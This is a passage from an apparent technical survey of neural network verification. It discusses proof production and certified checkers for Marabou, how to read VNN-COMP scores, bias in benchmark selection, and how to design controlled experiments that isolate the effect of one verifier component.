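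Marabou's checker needs no division, which makes its arithmetic more stable than the verifier's. If rounding has led Marabou to a false conclusion, the check fails at some leaf and the user gets a warning.

The overhead comes from recording the multipliers, storing the tree and checking it. Although a counterexample is always short, a proof of safety may have to be long. If a method always produced proofs of polynomial size, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. The tree also grows with the search, so a search with a billion subproblems could produce a proof with hundreds of millions of entries.

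Two projects try to make proofs smaller. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) looks for parts the verifier can leave out, and measures the reduction in size and the extra time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses CORA to build a smaller network that stands in for the original, and Marabou to produce a proof of the property for that smaller network. The user also needs a proof that the smaller network covers all of the original's behavior.

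The checker must be reliable too. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the advantage of proofs is that only a small checker has to be verified, instead of a large program built for speed. Marabou's original checker was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) replaces it with a version written in Imandra, a language in which the developers can also prove that the checker is correct.

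The organisers of VNN-COMP want to require proofs eventually. The fast GPU tools may be better suited to producing them than they seem, because any slopes between 0 and 1 and any non-negative multipliers give a sound bound. In principle, β-CROWN could save the slopes and multipliers for each leaf, and a checker could use them to repeat the backward pass in exact arithmetic. One exact pass per leaf would be slow for a large network, but the checker would not have to repeat the tuning.

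### What the scores can't separate

A competition score depends on the algorithm, its implementation, the hardware and the settings, so a difference between two tools' scores can come from any of these.

PyRAT earned 77% of the maximum score in 2025, on a machine without a GPU, and 76% in 2026, on a machine with one. The benchmarks, the rival tools and PyRAT's own code also changed between those years, so these scores don't show what effect the GPU had. Comparing whole tools on machines that cost the same to rent is sensible, but it doesn't show how two algorithms would compare on the same machine.

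Teams also tune their verifiers to different degrees. They may choose settings for each benchmark, and NNV's developers adapt their whole approach to the benchmark, but NeuralSAT runs with the same settings everywhere. Its lower score may therefore partly reflect less tuning, though fixed settings are an advantage for a user who has no time to tune.

The choice of instances also affects the scores. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, one of them with outside collaborators. For CIFAR-100, the team removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, which makes the benchmark harder but also lowers the score of any tool with similar bounds and no search, and SuperSimple proved nothing on it. Another benchmark is biased against α,β-CROWN. Its author chose 18 of the 60 instances because α,β-CROWN had failed to settle them within 1,000 seconds.

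SuperSimple comes closest to a controlled comparison. Like α,β-CROWN, it computes bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, but it runs only a PGD attack, CROWN and α-CROWN, with no splitting. On the 16 benchmarks where SuperSimple solved anything, it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,087 for α,β-CROWN, and proved 544 properties, compared with 1,607. A simple attack therefore refutes most of the false properties in these benchmarks, but most of the true ones need more than a single tuned bound. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, however, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the search from that of the hardware.

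An experiment can isolate the effect of one component by changing only that component within a single code base. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) does this by adding a step to α,β-CROWN that learns from trial splits and stores the results in a SAT solver. Both versions ran on the same type of server, with 96 processor cores and one A100 GPU for each benchmark. The new version proved more properties and took less time on average on all four benchmarks, and the added step took between 0.2% and 6% of the total time.

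Changing one component at a time can miss interactions between components. To measure how much of a verifier's advantage comes from its split multipliers and how much from its GPU, we would run the same program with and without the multipliers, on both a CPU and a GPU. If the multipliers halve the running time on the CPU but cut it by only a tenth on the GPU, their benefit depends on the hardware and can't be given as a single number.

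All four versions should start from the same pre-activation bounds and use the same splitting rule and time limits. Each should get the same amount of tuning, on instances outside the final test. For every instance, the experiment should record the answer, the number of subproblems and the time spent on each subproblem. It should count proofs separately from counterexamples, and include some instances with known answers to catch any change that makes the verifier faster by making it unsound.

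The result may still depend on the rest of the program. Davis and colleagues tested lookahead branching in both Marabou and α,β-CROWN, and the size of the gain differed greatly between the two. Repeating the experiment in a second code base would show whether an improvement comes from the algorithm itself or only from combining it with one tool.
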